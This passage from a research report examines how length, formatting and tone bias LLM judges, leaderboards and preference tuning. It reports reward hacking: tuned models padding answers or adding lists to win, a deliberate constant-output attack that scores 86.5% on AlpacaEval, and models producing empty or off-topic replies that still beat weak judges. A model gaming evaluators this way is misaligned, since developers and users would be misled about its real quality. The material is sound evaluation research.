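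### When an answer is longer because it is better

In the problem about numbers below 1,000, the correct solution is longer than the one that stops at 301 because it includes an extra step. If a model often wins because it includes such steps, its longer answers will win more often, and the regression will attribute part of the effect of its reasoning to φ. Setting the length term to zero then removes credit for real improvement along with any advantage from padding, because the formula accounts for an answer's length but not for what the extra words contribute.

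Dubois and colleagues accept that their score assumes people want to compare answers as if they were equally long. People often don't, because a longer answer can be more informative, as the chat model's longer answers were in the study by Lake and colleagues.

This is a reason to read the raw and length-controlled win rates together, not to go back to the raw one alone. If tuning adds ten points to the raw win rate and none to the length-controlled one, the gain came with longer answers. Neither win rate shows whether the extra length was useful, which depends on what the answers contain.

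### A model that never writes briefly

Estimating how answer length affects a model's score requires both long and short answers from that model, a condition statisticians call positivity. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues, 2024) pointed out that AlpacaEval doesn't check for it.

Suppose a model's answers are so consistently longer than the baseline's that tanh(d / s) is close to 1 on every prompt. Then a model term of 0.2 with a length coefficient of 0.8, a model term of 1.0 with a coefficient of 0, and a model term of −0.3 with a coefficient of 1.3 all predict a win rate of 73%. All three fit the judge's verdicts equally well, but their length-controlled win rates are 55%, 73% and 43%.

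In practice, whether the correction separates quality from length depends on a detail of how the regression is fitted. Dubois and colleagues add a small penalty for large length coefficients to stop developers from raising their corrected score by cutting every weak answer down to a few characters. Without the penalty, the regression attributes the short answers' losses to their length, and the corrected score rises. When they tried this on GPT-4's answers, the raw win rate was 3.7% and the corrected one 25.9%. The penalty lowered the corrected figure to 12.2% by making the regression attribute verdicts to the model term, rather than to length, where it can. For a model that always writes long answers, however, this would tend to leave the benefit of length in the score.

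D'Oosterlinck and colleagues suspected such an error in their own results. They tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on about 29,000 answers from a stronger model, used as demonstrations. Its length-controlled win rate rose by 7.0 points, while its answers grew by 1,883 characters on average. On MixEval-Hard, a test with known right answers, the best checkpoint gained 2.5 points in one version and 5.1 in another. They tuned a second model on a similar number of preference pairs, in which the chosen answer was a light revision of the rejected one. It gained more on both versions of MixEval-Hard (7.7 and 6.0 points) but less in length-controlled win rate (5.1 points), and its answers grew by only 520 characters.

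The two tests measure different things, so the mismatch is a warning sign but not proof. If a model writes only long answers, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues propose asking it for some short ones and including them in the estimate.

### Lists, headings and a friendly tone

Judges may also prefer an answer for its layout. In July 2024 the small model GPT-4o-mini came close to the top of Chatbot Arena, ahead of models that most people considered stronger. *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena*, a post in the newsletter Interconnects, reviews the model's contests with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and describes GPT-4o-mini's distinctive style, which used many lists and line breaks. Claude also refused slightly too many requests, so layout doesn't fully explain the result.

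LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), from the group that then ran the site, extended the correction to layout. Arena's ranking already used the Bradley–Terry model, with a strength β for each language model. The new version adds a term for differences in style:

P(A beats B) = σ( β_A − β_B + γ · z )

Here z lists the differences between the two answers in length and in the number of headers, lists and bold passages, and γ contains a coefficient for each difference. LMSYS divided each difference by the sum of the two answers' values, because 20 extra tokens matter more when an answer has 20 tokens than when it has 500.

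Length had the largest coefficient, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. Between two equally strong models, a one-unit difference in the length measure gives the longer answer a 56% chance of winning, while a one-unit difference in the list measure gives the answer with more lists a 51% chance. When LMSYS left length out, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, because longer answers tend to contain more lists. AlpacaEval's length term must likewise pick up some of the effect of layout, but the score doesn't show how much.

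With all four features controlled, GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th place to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. The top two places stayed the same.

Arena's version also eases the positivity problem. AlpacaEval estimates a separate length coefficient for each model, but Arena uses the same γ for all of them, so other models' short answers help estimate the effect of length for a model that never writes any. This assumes that an extra paragraph is worth the same whichever model wrote it. Arena's analysis also shares the first weakness of AlpacaEval's correction, because some things that lengthen an answer also improve it. LMSYS gives the example of step-by-step reasoning.

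In April 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added controls for the number of emojis and for tone, which a Gemini model rated on a five-step scale. Answers with a very positive tone beat neutral ones 64% of the time. But when the regression also included length and layout, the coefficients for tone ranged only from −0.043 for negative to 0.029 for very positive, compared with 0.238 for length, and emojis had almost no effect. With these controls, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the rankings, and the plainer Claude 3.7 rose.

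Tone is also hard to separate from substance. In the votes, "very negative" answers beat "negative" ones 65% of the time, but the post's samples of the two differ in accuracy as well as tone. The very negative sample is right that nobody has ever transported Egypt across the Golden Gate Bridge. The negative sample has the wrong answer, seven, for how many sisters a girl has if each of her three brothers has two sisters.

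The Llama 4 entry showed that developers tune for Arena votes. Arena said in a statement, reproduced by Willison (2025), that the entry was a "customized model to optimize for human preference" and that Meta should have made this clearer. Arena added the publicly released version separately and tightened its rules.

### Leaderboards since 2025

Style control has spread beyond Arena. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a leaderboard built on votes people cast during ordinary chats. An answer 2,000 tokens shorter than its rival won 20% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. The ranking therefore controls for length, as well as for formatting and the time an answer takes to load. The choice of controls can matter as much as the decision to have any. Controlling for length alone moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from 1st place to 4th. Controlling for formatting alone moved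 OpenAI's o3, which often returned plain text, from 9th to 5th, but with all three controls it was 9th again.

Voters also tended to prefer the answer that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests a wait may make an answer seem carefully thought out, but slower models may also write better answers for reasons the regression doesn't include.

Such rankings are also a poor measure of difficult reasoning. Only 4% of the prompts on Scale AI's leaderboard were reasoning tasks and 12.4% were coding tasks. Versions of Claude with extended thinking did better than the ordinary versions on hard prompts, but there were too few hard prompts to affect the ranking. A preference dataset that improved a model's mathematics might barely change the model's rank.

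Arena has found that no single correction suits every task. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* records that in August 2025 it stopped applying style control by default to its ranking of models that search the web, because style affected votes differently there. In May 2026 it began to correct for two more biases in votes from contests that it inserts into ordinary chats. Voters favored the answer on the left and models from the company whose model they had just been talking to. Arena still used a style-controlled text ranking that year. When the user andreferretti complained in *Text style control is out of sync* that the public copy lacked a new model, Arena's staff updated it.

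### Well written and wrong

Even if two answers match in length, layout and tone, one of them may be false. In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) studied how much correctness matters to LLM judges on Arena-Hard-Auto, a 500-question test. They asked four judges for an overall verdict and separate verdicts on five qualities. Across the models they tested, the style verdict correlated at 0.999 with the overall verdict. The correlation was 0.88 for correctness, 0.73 for safety and 0.11 for conciseness.

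The correlations alone don't prove that style determines the verdict, because the same judge gave all the scores, and a favorable overall impression of an answer may raise every one of them. So Feuer and colleagues also altered the answers of one DPO-tuned model and had GPT-4o-mini judge them again. They changed an important fact in each answer by hand, for example replacing "always" with "never". They had a language model make the other changes, with instructions to keep every factual claim.

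| Change to every answer | Fall in the judged score |
|---|---|
| Bland, repetitive wording | 8% |
| One important fact made false | 13% |
| Much shorter | 63% |
| Sarcastic, irritating tone | 96% |

It is hard to defend a scale on which sarcasm lowers a score seven times as much as a serious error. One could defend a small penalty for a single false statement in a long and otherwise sound answer, and the shortened answers may have lost something despite the instructions. The judges date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may catch more mistakes. Human judges are not a safe alternative. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji had crowd workers, experts and language models compare deliberately flawed answers, and reported a troubling bias in how evaluators treat factual errors.

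The same weakness distorts comparisons before and after preference tuning. Feuer and colleagues trained a version of Llama-3-8B with DPO on about 60,000 preference pairs, far more than a small dataset would contain. The model's score from the LLM judge rose from 18.0 to 40.8, while its average on tests of world knowledge fell from 23.6 to 21.8.

LLM judges have other biases, including one toward their own answers. Dubois and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large each judge the same five models. All three judges ranked the models in the same order, and both Claude and Mistral placed GPT-4 Turbo above themselves. But Mistral Large's win rate was 45.5% when it was the judge and 28.2% when Claude was the judge.

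These results also limit what a correlation of 0.98 with Chatbot Arena can show. Feuer and colleagues compared eight leading models' scores on several benchmarks. LiveBench and HELM, which both rely on known answers, correlated at 0.94 with each other but only at 0.65 and 0.68 with Chatbot Arena. Eight models is a small sample, but the gap suggests that a benchmark's scores can correlate closely with voters' preferences and much less closely with tests of accuracy.

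In an extreme case, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, built a "model" that returned the same irrelevant text to every prompt. Its length-controlled win rate was 86.5%, higher than its raw 76.9% because the text was short. This was a deliberate attack that ordinary preference tuning would not produce, but it shows that a high length-controlled win rate does not prove that a model has answered the questions at all.

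One solution is to give the judge a narrower task. MixEval-Hard uses a language model only to decide whether an answer agrees with a known correct one, which is why D'Oosterlinck and colleagues relied on it more than on AlpacaEval. Arena has taken a similar approach with agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. Its agent ranking, launched in June 2026, uses events during the work, such as whether users download the resulting files or have to ask again. Since October, an LLM judge has also checked whether each command an agent ran failed because of the agent's own mistake.

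## How much of the gain from preference training is length and formatting?

A length-controlled win rate compares finished models, so it can't show whether training rewarded better content or just more words. To find out, researchers have examined the rewards, and have changed the data or the loss so that longer answers lose their advantage.

### Reward gains at similar length

In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Xu and colleagues used PPO to tune Llama-7B on three preference datasets, all larger than the small sets this report is about. In WebGPT, human annotators compared answers to open-ended questions. Stack contains technical answers from Stack Exchange, ranked by upvotes. RLCD contains conversations in which a language model wrote both the preferred and the rejected answer, and was prompted, for example, to make the rejected one unhelpful.

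PPO raised the reward on all three, but it also made the answers longer. To separate the two effects, Singhal and colleagues sorted the answers into bands 20 tokens wide and measured how much the average reward rose within each band. The non-length reward gain is the average of these rises, weighted by the number of answers in each band. It excludes any gain from answers moving into longer bands.

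Suppose that before PPO, 80 of 100 answers have 100 to 119 tokens and an average reward of 0, and the other 20 have 200 to 219 tokens and an average reward of 1. After PPO, 20 answers are in the short band, with an average reward of 0.2, and 80 are in the long band, with an average of 1.1. The overall average rises from 0.2 to 0.92, a gain of 0.72, but the gains within the short and long bands are 0.2 and 0.1. Each band holds half of the 200 answers from before and after PPO, so the non-length reward gain is the average of those two gains, 0.15, or 21% of the total.

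| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference pairs | 19,600 | 100,000 | 40,000 |
| Average tokens before and after PPO | 100, 230 | 203, 257 | 59, 94 |
| Total reward gain | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Non-length reward gain | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Share of the gain that survives | 2% | 53% | 27% |

Stack's high share is partly an artifact, because its answers were already close to the maximum length and could hardly get longer. On WebGPT and Stack, few bands contained answers from both before and after PPO. Singhal and colleagues therefore repeated the test with a stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model, and the shares were 15%, 57% and 19%.

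Like AlpacaEval's correction, the non-length reward gain can count real improvement as length. In one of the paper's examples, a question asks which of four mixtures a magnet would separate. The starting model picked paper cups and plastic cups. After PPO, it correctly picked iron nails and aluminum nails, and added a long paragraph on why the other options fail. The two answers fall in different length bands, so the measure doesn't count this improvement.

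### A reward for length alone

Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that ignores content:

reward = 1 − |length / L − 1|

The reward is highest when an answer has exactly L tokens, with L set to 156 for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. Training kept the penalty for moving away from the starting model. A panel of OpenAI models then compared answers to 500 prompts. A further comparison used the longest of eight answers sampled from the starting model.

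| Win rate against the starting model | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| PPO with the length reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Longest of eight samples | 48% | 57% | 52% |

The learned reward did no better than a reward for hitting a target length, but the judges weren't necessarily judging by length alone. On WebGPT, the longest of eight samples averaged 141 tokens and lost slightly more often than it won. The model trained for length averaged 118 tokens and won 56% of the time, so the training must have changed something besides length.

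Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty was responsible. Repetitive padding would take the model far from its starting point, which the penalty discourages, so the model may have lengthened its answers by describing things more fully instead. When they removed the penalty, the WebGPT and RLCD answers grew much longer, but their win rates fell to 53% and 51%. If this explanation is right, the length reward elicited fuller answers that the model could already write. But the judges were language models, and nobody checked whether the fuller answers were more often right.

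### What shorter answers cost

Singhal and colleagues also tried to stop the growth in length. On WebGPT, rescaling the reward during training cut the average length from 230 tokens to 128, and the resulting model still won 49% of comparisons with the standard PPO model. On the other two datasets, every change to PPO lowered the win rate. A direct penalty on length shortened RLCD answers from 94 tokens to 72, but they won only 44% of the time. On WebGPT and Stack, training with that penalty failed.

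Changing the preference data worked better in one case. Singhal and colleagues dropped pairs until longer and shorter answers were chosen equally often at each difference in length. In the original datasets, the longer answer was chosen in 56% of WebGPT pairs, 60% of Stack pairs and 63% of RLCD pairs. These imbalances were mild, but the reward models' scores correlated with length at 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67, respectively.

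On Stack, a reward model trained on the balanced pairs lost its correlation with length. PPO then produced answers of 148 tokens, which were shorter than the starting model's and beat the standard PPO answers 57% of the time. On WebGPT, the reward model trained on balanced pairs picked the preferred answer 53% of the time, barely better than chance. On RLCD, balancing hardly reduced the correlation with length. So Stack's upvotes on technical answers contained a usable signal besides length, but the reward model learned almost none from the WebGPT comparisons.

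Newer reward models may instead be biased toward concise answers. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested whether reward models score correct solutions to school mathematics problems above incorrect ones. A model built on the older DeBERTa network did so 50% of the time when the correct solution was concise and 84% when it was verbose. After a correction for length, it was near chance on both. An 8-billion-parameter model from AllenAI did so 81% of the time when the correct solution was concise and 56% when it was verbose. The correction raised its result on verbose solutions to 76%.

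### Length in direct preference optimization

DPO can also lengthen answers, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), Park, Ermon and colleagues used DPO to tune Pythia, a 2.8-billion-parameter model, on Anthropic's dialogue preferences and on summaries of Reddit posts. The chosen dialogue answers averaged 80 tokens and the rejected ones 76, but the tuned model's answers were about twice as long as either.

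On the dialogue data, answers almost doubled in length within the first tenth of the first pass, or roughly 16,000 of about 160,000 pairs. The win rate peaked at that point, and further training only made the answers longer.

DPO's implied reward, β log(π/π₀), had little correlation with length on answers from the dataset, but length explained 30% to 46% of its variation on answers that the tuned model wrote itself. A developer who tested the model only on held-out preference pairs would therefore have seen little sign of a length bias.

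Park and colleagues subtract a charge of α per token from the reward and repeat the derivation of DPO. The new loss is

loss = −log σ(margin + α(|y⁺| − |y⁻|))

where |y| is an answer's length in tokens and the margin is the same as in ordinary DPO. The new term attributes part of each preference to length, so that the model's probabilities don't have to account for it. AlpacaEval's regression does something similar, except that it estimates the effect of length, whereas here the developer chooses α.

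Suppose α is 0.01 and the chosen answer is 100 tokens longer than the rejected one. At the start of training the margin is 0, so the expression inside σ is 1, and the weight on the pair's update falls from 0.5 to 0.27. If the chosen answer is 100 tokens shorter, the weight rises to 0.73. Pairs in which the shorter answer was chosen therefore count almost three times as much as pairs in which the longer one was.

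With this correction, answers stayed much closer to their original length. Win rates, as judged by GPT-4, rose slightly on dialogue and fell slightly on summaries, but neither change was statistically significant, so most of the judged gain remained without the extra words. Compared with ordinary DPO models whose answers were equally long, the corrected models had win rates up to 20% higher on dialogue and 15% higher on summaries. That comparison favors the corrected models, because only a high β had kept the ordinary models' answers short, and a high β also limits everything else a model can learn.

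### Averages instead of totals

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, remove the effect of length by averaging over tokens. Their loss also does without the frozen copy:

loss = −log σ((β / |y⁺|) log π(y⁺|x) − (β / |y⁻|) log π(y⁻|x) − γ)

Here γ is the minimum lead the chosen answer should have over the rejected one. An answer of 200 tokens, each with a log-probability of −1, has a total of −200, while an equally fluent answer of 100 tokens has a total of −100. If the loss compared totals, the longer answer would need an average log-probability above −0.5 to score higher than the shorter one. Both answers average −1, so comparing averages gives neither an advantage.

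Meng and colleagues tested four models on about 60,000 prompts from UltraFeedback. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval.

| Starting model | Before | DPO | DPO with Park and colleagues' term | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B after SFT | 8.4 | 15.1 | 17.4 | 21.5 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 17.1 | 26.8 | 27.3 | 32.1 |
| Llama-3-8B after SFT | 6.2 | 18.2 | 17.6 | 22.0 |
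| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 26.0 | 40.3 | 41.1 | 44.7 |

Removing the averaging from SimPO lowered the two Mistral models' scores to 11.9 and 19.1 and led them to write long, repetitive answers. Ordinary DPO avoided this problem because dividing by the frozen copy's probability already offsets some of the effect of length. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, DPO raised the raw win rate by 12.6 points and the length-controlled one by 14.3, while the average answer shrank from 1,899 to 1,837 characters. Longer answers therefore can't explain that gain, but layout and tone could.

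The contrast with Pythia suggests that length exploitation depends on the data and settings rather than being built into DPO. For the two Instruct models, Meng and colleagues sampled both answers in each pair from the model they were about to train, and carefully tuned each method's settings. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), which proposes another correction to the loss, reports better performance with answers 10% to 40% shorter.

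### Bold text, lists and emojis

In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) built pairs of answers that were identical except for one kind of formatting. GPT-4 Turbo preferred the version with bold text 90% of the time, the version with emojis 87%, and the version with a list 76%.

A reward model can learn to prefer lists from very few examples. Zhang and colleagues first trained one on a version of UltraFeedback filtered to remove lists, and it was neutral, preferring lists 51% of the time. They then added pairs in which the only difference was that the chosen answer had a list. When these pairs made up 0.14% of the data, at most about 100 pairs, the preference for lists rose to 71.5%, and at 0.7% of the data it was 77.5%. These pairs gave a purer signal than ordinary data would, and nothing in the filtered data contradicted them.

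DPO then passed the bias on to the model it trained. Llama-3-8B-Instruct already used a lot of bold text and lists, and it used more after DPO on preferences from any of the reward models, including the one trained on no formatted examples.

Deleting every pair that contained formatting eliminated the bias, but it also cut the data by 57%, and the reward model's accuracy on reasoning pairs fell from 85.1% to 81.4%. A better method trained the reward model to produce two scores that together predict the preference. An extra term in the loss keeps one score uncorrelated with the number of bold words or list items, so the preference for formatting ends up in the other score, which developers can discard. The preference for bold text fell from 89% to 50.5% and for lists from 92.5% to 53%, while accuracy on reasoning pairs rose to 89.7%.

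### Two models, two styles

Correcting for length leaves every other habit in place. This matters most for data like Olmo 3's delta-learning pairs, in which a large model wrote all the chosen answers and a small model all the rejected ones. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, work out how well one stylistic habit predicts the label in such data. If the habit appears in a share p₁ of the large model's answers and p₂ of the small model's, it alone identifies the chosen answer with accuracy

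½ + ½ |p₁ − p₂|

If the large model uses bold text in 90% of its answers and the small one in 30%, bold text predicts the right label 80% of the time, no matter how many pairs the two models produce.

Curci and colleagues used DPO with length averaging to tune a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model on about 128,000 examples. Its average score on four tests of mathematics, truthfulness and instruction following rose by 4.80 points when the answers came from many models and were ranked by an LLM judge. When the answers came from a single pair of models, the score fell by 0.14 points on average across pairs. For some of these pairs, the chosen answer was longer slightly less than half of the time, so length wasn't the cause. A simple classifier using only features such as bold text and hash marks distinguished chosen from rejected mathematics answers well for one of these pairs, and perfectly for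 another pair of models.

Curci and colleagues didn't manipulate the style features directly, so the evidence that style caused the poor results is indirect. When they drew answers from nine models without a judge, average gains rose for three of the four models they trained, for example from 0.82 to 2.00 points for Gemma-2-2B, but stayed well below those from the judged data. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues more broadly that correcting a single bias redirects training toward others.

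### Cancelling style as a whole

Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026), in *Style-Debiased DPO*, tried to remove all differences in style at once and scored the results against an answer key. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on synthetic text about 265 articles, then built 52,582 pairs with a reference answer as chosen and the model's own answer as rejected. In about two thirds of the pairs, the model's answer was factually correct and differed from the reference only in style. Ordinary DPO lowers the probability of these correct answers along with the wrong ones.

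Yamamoto and Kawahara swapped the labels in the pairs that differ only in style and gave those pairs half the weight. There are two of these pairs for every pair with a real error, so the style differences cancel at the start of training (1 − 2 × ½ = 0), while the factual difference remains.

| Training | Best accuracy on questions about the articles |
|---|---|
| Before preference tuning | 56.2% |
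| DPO, original settings | 52.8% |
| DPO, best settings found | 56.5% |
| DPO corrected for length only | 57.3% |
| DPO with style cancelled | 59.2% |

Across three random seeds, the full method averaged 58.6%, with a standard deviation of 1.75 points, and beat the starting model each time. The gain from correcting length alone is too small to distinguish from chance. With only length corrected, the model's answers shrank to the word "Answer" and a letter. The model trained without the reward for style was more accurate, and it wrote about 200 words, setting out the relevant facts before choosing.

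### Are small datasets more prone to the shortcut?

Controlled studies of ordinary preference data with 10,000 pairs or fewer are scarce. The experiment by Moya and colleagues used 5,000 pairs of invented hotels, but its irrelevant features were facts about the hotels rather than style. *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) used only 65 to 325 pairs to train a model to write sonnets and did not control for length. DPO improved a text-overlap score by at most 0.28 points over SFT, so there was little gain that length or formatting could explain.

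Using a small dataset gives some protection against length and formatting bias. Fewer updates leave the model closer to its starting point, and a developer can inspect or balance a few thousand pairs by hand. Training on a fixed set also avoids repeatedly generating and scoring new answers, which amplified formatting most in Zhang and colleagues' experiments.

Models learn style quickly. Pythia's answers had nearly doubled in length after roughly 16,000 pairs. The version with the length correction kept improving for two full passes through the data, which suggests that better content takes longer to learn. Zhang and colleagues found about as much format bias after 20,000 pairs as after 60,000. *DCRM* (2025) reports that DPO changes a model's answers in much the same ways that the chosen answers differed from the rejected ones, whether or not those differences were relevant to quality. A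 small dataset will therefore probably change a model less than a large one, but style is likely to make up a larger share of the change unless the developer has balanced the pairs.

A simple check before training is to count how often the chosen answer is the longer one, or the one with more headings and lists. A figure near 50% doesn't rule out a problem. The longer answer won in only 56% of WebGPT pairs, yet almost all of the reward gain there came from length.

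## Do preference-tuned models know more or score higher on tests with right answers?

Tests with an answer key avoid judges' biases. If preference tuning adds knowledge or improves reasoning, scores on these tests should rise. Sometimes they do, but the gains depend heavily on what the test measures.

### One model, fourteen datasets

Ivison and colleagues used DPO to tune a 13-billion-parameter model, Tülu 2, separately on each of 14 public preference datasets, and gave each resulting model 11 tests. The first section described the result for one of these datasets, 34,269 pairs from Chatbot Arena. Five of the others had fewer than 13,000 pairs, which puts them in or near the small range.

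| Dataset | Pairs | Factuality | Reasoning | Coding | Truthfulness | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (after SFT) | – | 55.4 | 47.8 | 45.1 | 56.6 | 44.2 |
| PRM800k | 6,949 | 55.3 | 49.7 | 46.6 | 54.7 | 43.4 |
| Capybara | 7,563 | 55.2 | 46.4 | 46.4 | 57.5 | 46.1 |
| HelpSteer | 9,270 | 55.2 | 48.2 | 46.5 | 60.3 | 45.2 |
| AlpacaFarm Human | 9,686 | 55.3 | 47.6 | 43.3 | 56.1 | 44.5 |
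| Orca | 12,859 | 55.5 | 46.8 | 46.0 | 57.9 | 46.2 |

The factuality column reports scores on a single test, MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions on subjects from law to physics. Reasoning averages scores on GSM8K, which has school mathematics problems, and BIG-Bench Hard, a mixture of puzzles and language tasks. Coding is pass@10 on two sets of programming problems. Truthfulness is measured by TruthfulQA, whose questions are designed to elicit popular misconceptions, and an answer counts only if two trained classifiers rate it both true and informative. Instruction following combines two versions of AlpacaEval with IFEval, in which a program checks whether an answer obeys instructions such as "write in more than 400 words".

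None of the five datasets changed the factuality score by more than 0.2 points. Across all 14 datasets, it stayed between 54.7 and 55.7, even with 500,000 pairs. Reasoning scores ranged from 46.4 to 49.7, and the highest came from PRM800k, whose pairs contrast correct and incorrect solutions to mathematics problems. Most of the changes in the table are small and come with little information about random variation, so a difference of a point or two shouldn't carry much weight.

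MMLU tests broad knowledge well because a model has to pick an option and can't gain by hedging or writing more. But a set of 9,000 chat answers could teach a model several hundred facts that never come up in MMLU. The flat scores therefore rule out a general rise or fall in knowledge, but not small-scale learning.

The small datasets did little for instruction following either, with changes from −0.8 to +2.0 points. UltraFeedback, with 60,908 pairs, raised the instruction-following score to 52.8, and 20,465 pairs from an earlier Chatbot Arena collection raised it to 50.8. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, since 500,000 pairs from Stack Exchange left the score at 44.6. Ivison and colleagues also trained on five subsets of UltraFeedback, each with about 10,000 pairs. These raised the score to between 46.2 and 48.7, roughly a quarter to a half of the full dataset's gain. Factuality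 after these runs was again between 55.2 and 55.5.

### More truthful, but not more knowledgeable

Training on the full UltraFeedback dataset raised truthfulness from 56.6 to 69.3 and left factuality at 55.3. Meta's Llama 2 Chat, built on the same pretrained model as Tülu 2, scored 88.0 for truthfulness but only 53.2 for factuality. If higher truthfulness scores came from knowing more, factuality scores would probably be at least a little higher too.

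A more likely explanation is that a model has read both the myth and the correction during pretraining, and tuning makes it give the correction more often, which would be elicitation. The classifiers guard against a model raising its score by refusing to answer, because a refusal is not informative. But a model might still score higher by adding caution to answers it would otherwise have got wrong.

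The effect requires more than a small number of pairs. Training on an UltraFeedback subset of 811 pairs, with prompts from TruthfulQA itself, left the truthfulness score at 55.7, slightly below where it started.

A second comparison gives more reason to doubt that TruthfulQA measures knowledge. In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) tuned several models on five preference datasets with identical training settings. One dataset, Code-Preference-Pairs, contains only programming tasks, which are unlikely to teach a model about popular myths. Yet tuning on it raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's TruthfulQA score from 46.8 to 56.2. The same model's MMLU score fell from 62.3 to 60.0, and its score on ARC-Challenge, a test of school science, fell from 55.0 to 45.1. These effects depended on the model as well as the data, since the same dataset changed a similarly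 sized Qwen model's TruthfulQA score by only half a point and did not lower its ARC-Challenge score.

### High win rates from a model that has broken down

Multiple-choice tests can also reveal damage that doesn't show up in a win rate. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tracked win rate and test accuracy while tuning models with up to 7 billion parameters on 10,000 examples. The tuning method was online DPO, in which the model keeps writing new answers during training, a judge picks the better of two, and DPO trains on the judge's choice. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which the same judge prefers the tuned model's answer to that of the model before DPO. Accuracy is the average on seven multiple-choice tests, mostly of common sense and elementary science.

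The judges differed widely in strength. DeBERTa is a small, older reward model, Skywork is a newer one with 8 billion parameters, and GPT-5-mini is a general language model. The table shows the mean and standard deviation over three runs for two of the tuned models.

| Data and judge | Llama-3.2-3B: win rate | Llama-3.2-3B: change in accuracy | Qwen3-1.7B: win rate | Qwen3-1.7B: change in accuracy |
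|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, DeBERTa | 74% ± 39 | −11.5 ± 16.0 | 98% ± 1 | −5.3 ± 1.5 |
| Harmlessness, Skywork | 77% ± 3 | +0.2 ± 0.1 | 61% ± 3 | +1.2 ± 0.1 |
| Harmlessness, GPT-5-mini | 86% ± 3 | +0.1 ± 0.2 | 85% ± 1 | +0.5 ± 0.3 |
| Helpfulness, DeBERTa | 96% ± 1 | +2.2 ± 0.9 | 89% ± 0 | +0.8 ± 0.2 |
| UltraFeedback, Skywork | 46% ± 26 | −10.4 ± 17.9 | 43% ± 22 | −9.4 ± 15.8 |

Oh and colleagues report that models trained against DeBERTa often had win rates above 90% while accuracy fell by more than 10 points. But in the row with a mean accuracy change of −11.5 points, the average win rate is 74%, and the standard deviation of the accuracy change is 16.0 over three runs. That is what one would see if two runs lost a couple of points and the third lost about 30, so the model probably broke down in some runs and not in others. The result for Qwen3-1.7B is clearer. It won 98% of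 comparisons and lost about 5 points of accuracy, with little variation between runs.

In one of the paper's examples of a breakdown, a Llama model trained against DeBERTa was asked what naphthalene does and replied that an election had not been rigged. Gemma-2B, trained against a reward model built for safety, wrote shorter and shorter answers until, after 500 steps, all 16 sampled replies were empty. By then, its win rate was above 70%. An empty reply contains nothing harmful, so a judge that scores only safety has no basis for marking it down.

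The choice of judge matters because the same judge supplies the training signal and the final grade, so a model that exploits a weakness in the judge scores higher on both. A better judge removes some of these weaknesses, and GPT-5-mini's harmlessness labels produced high win rates with no loss of accuracy. But some runs against Skywork, a strong judge, also broke down on UltraFeedback, and training against DeBERTa, the weak judge, did no damage on the helpfulness data. The failed Skywork setting differed in that its average win rate was below 50%, which would have alerted a developer who never looked at accuracy.

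Where training went smoothly, tuning made the models' answers somewhat better liked but hardly changed their accuracy. With the full GPT-5 as judge, Qwen2.5-7B won 55% of comparisons after tuning on UltraFeedback, and its accuracy changed by 0.1 points.

### Better chosen answers

To study what makes some preference datasets better than others, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, separated how good the chosen answer is from how much better it is than the rejected one, two properties that usually go together.

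Pan and colleagues took 4,603 prompts from Open Assistant 2, a collection of volunteer-written conversations, and gathered five answers to each. A 27-billion-parameter reward model ranked the answers as best, high, medium, low and worst. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, already tuned on demonstrations, on different combinations of these answers. Each score is an average of three runs.

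| Chosen / rejected answer | Length-controlled win rate | MMLU | GSM8K | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 12.7 | 62.1 | 76.8 | 74.3 |
| Best / worst | 20.9 | 62.8 | 78.4 | 72.3 |
| Best / high | 19.6 | 62.7 | 78.4 | 72.1 |
| High / worst | 17.4 | 61.2 | 78.2 | 70.2 |
| Low / worst | 15.2 | 61.2 | 77.5 | 66.5 |

This is one of the few experiments that used a small set of ordinary preference data, ran each setting several times, and included both judged comparisons and tests with right answers. The best version raised the win rate by 8.2 points, a relative increase of nearly two thirds, but gained only 1.6 points on school mathematics and 0.7 on MMLU. It also lost 2.0 points on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows checkable instructions.

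When the chosen answer was the best of the five, it made little difference whether the rejected one was the worst or nearly as good. But when the chosen answer was poor, the model lost almost 8 points on IFEval, even though its win rate still went up.

Pan and colleagues repeated the comparison with pairs drawn from UltraFeedback. Raising the quality of the chosen answers while holding the gap between chosen and rejected answers roughly constant added 7.1 to 8.7 points to the win rate and 1.4 to 3.0 points to the MMLU score. Widening the gap while keeping the same chosen answers added only 0.8 to 1.4 points to the win rate and changed the MMLU score by at most 0.2 points.

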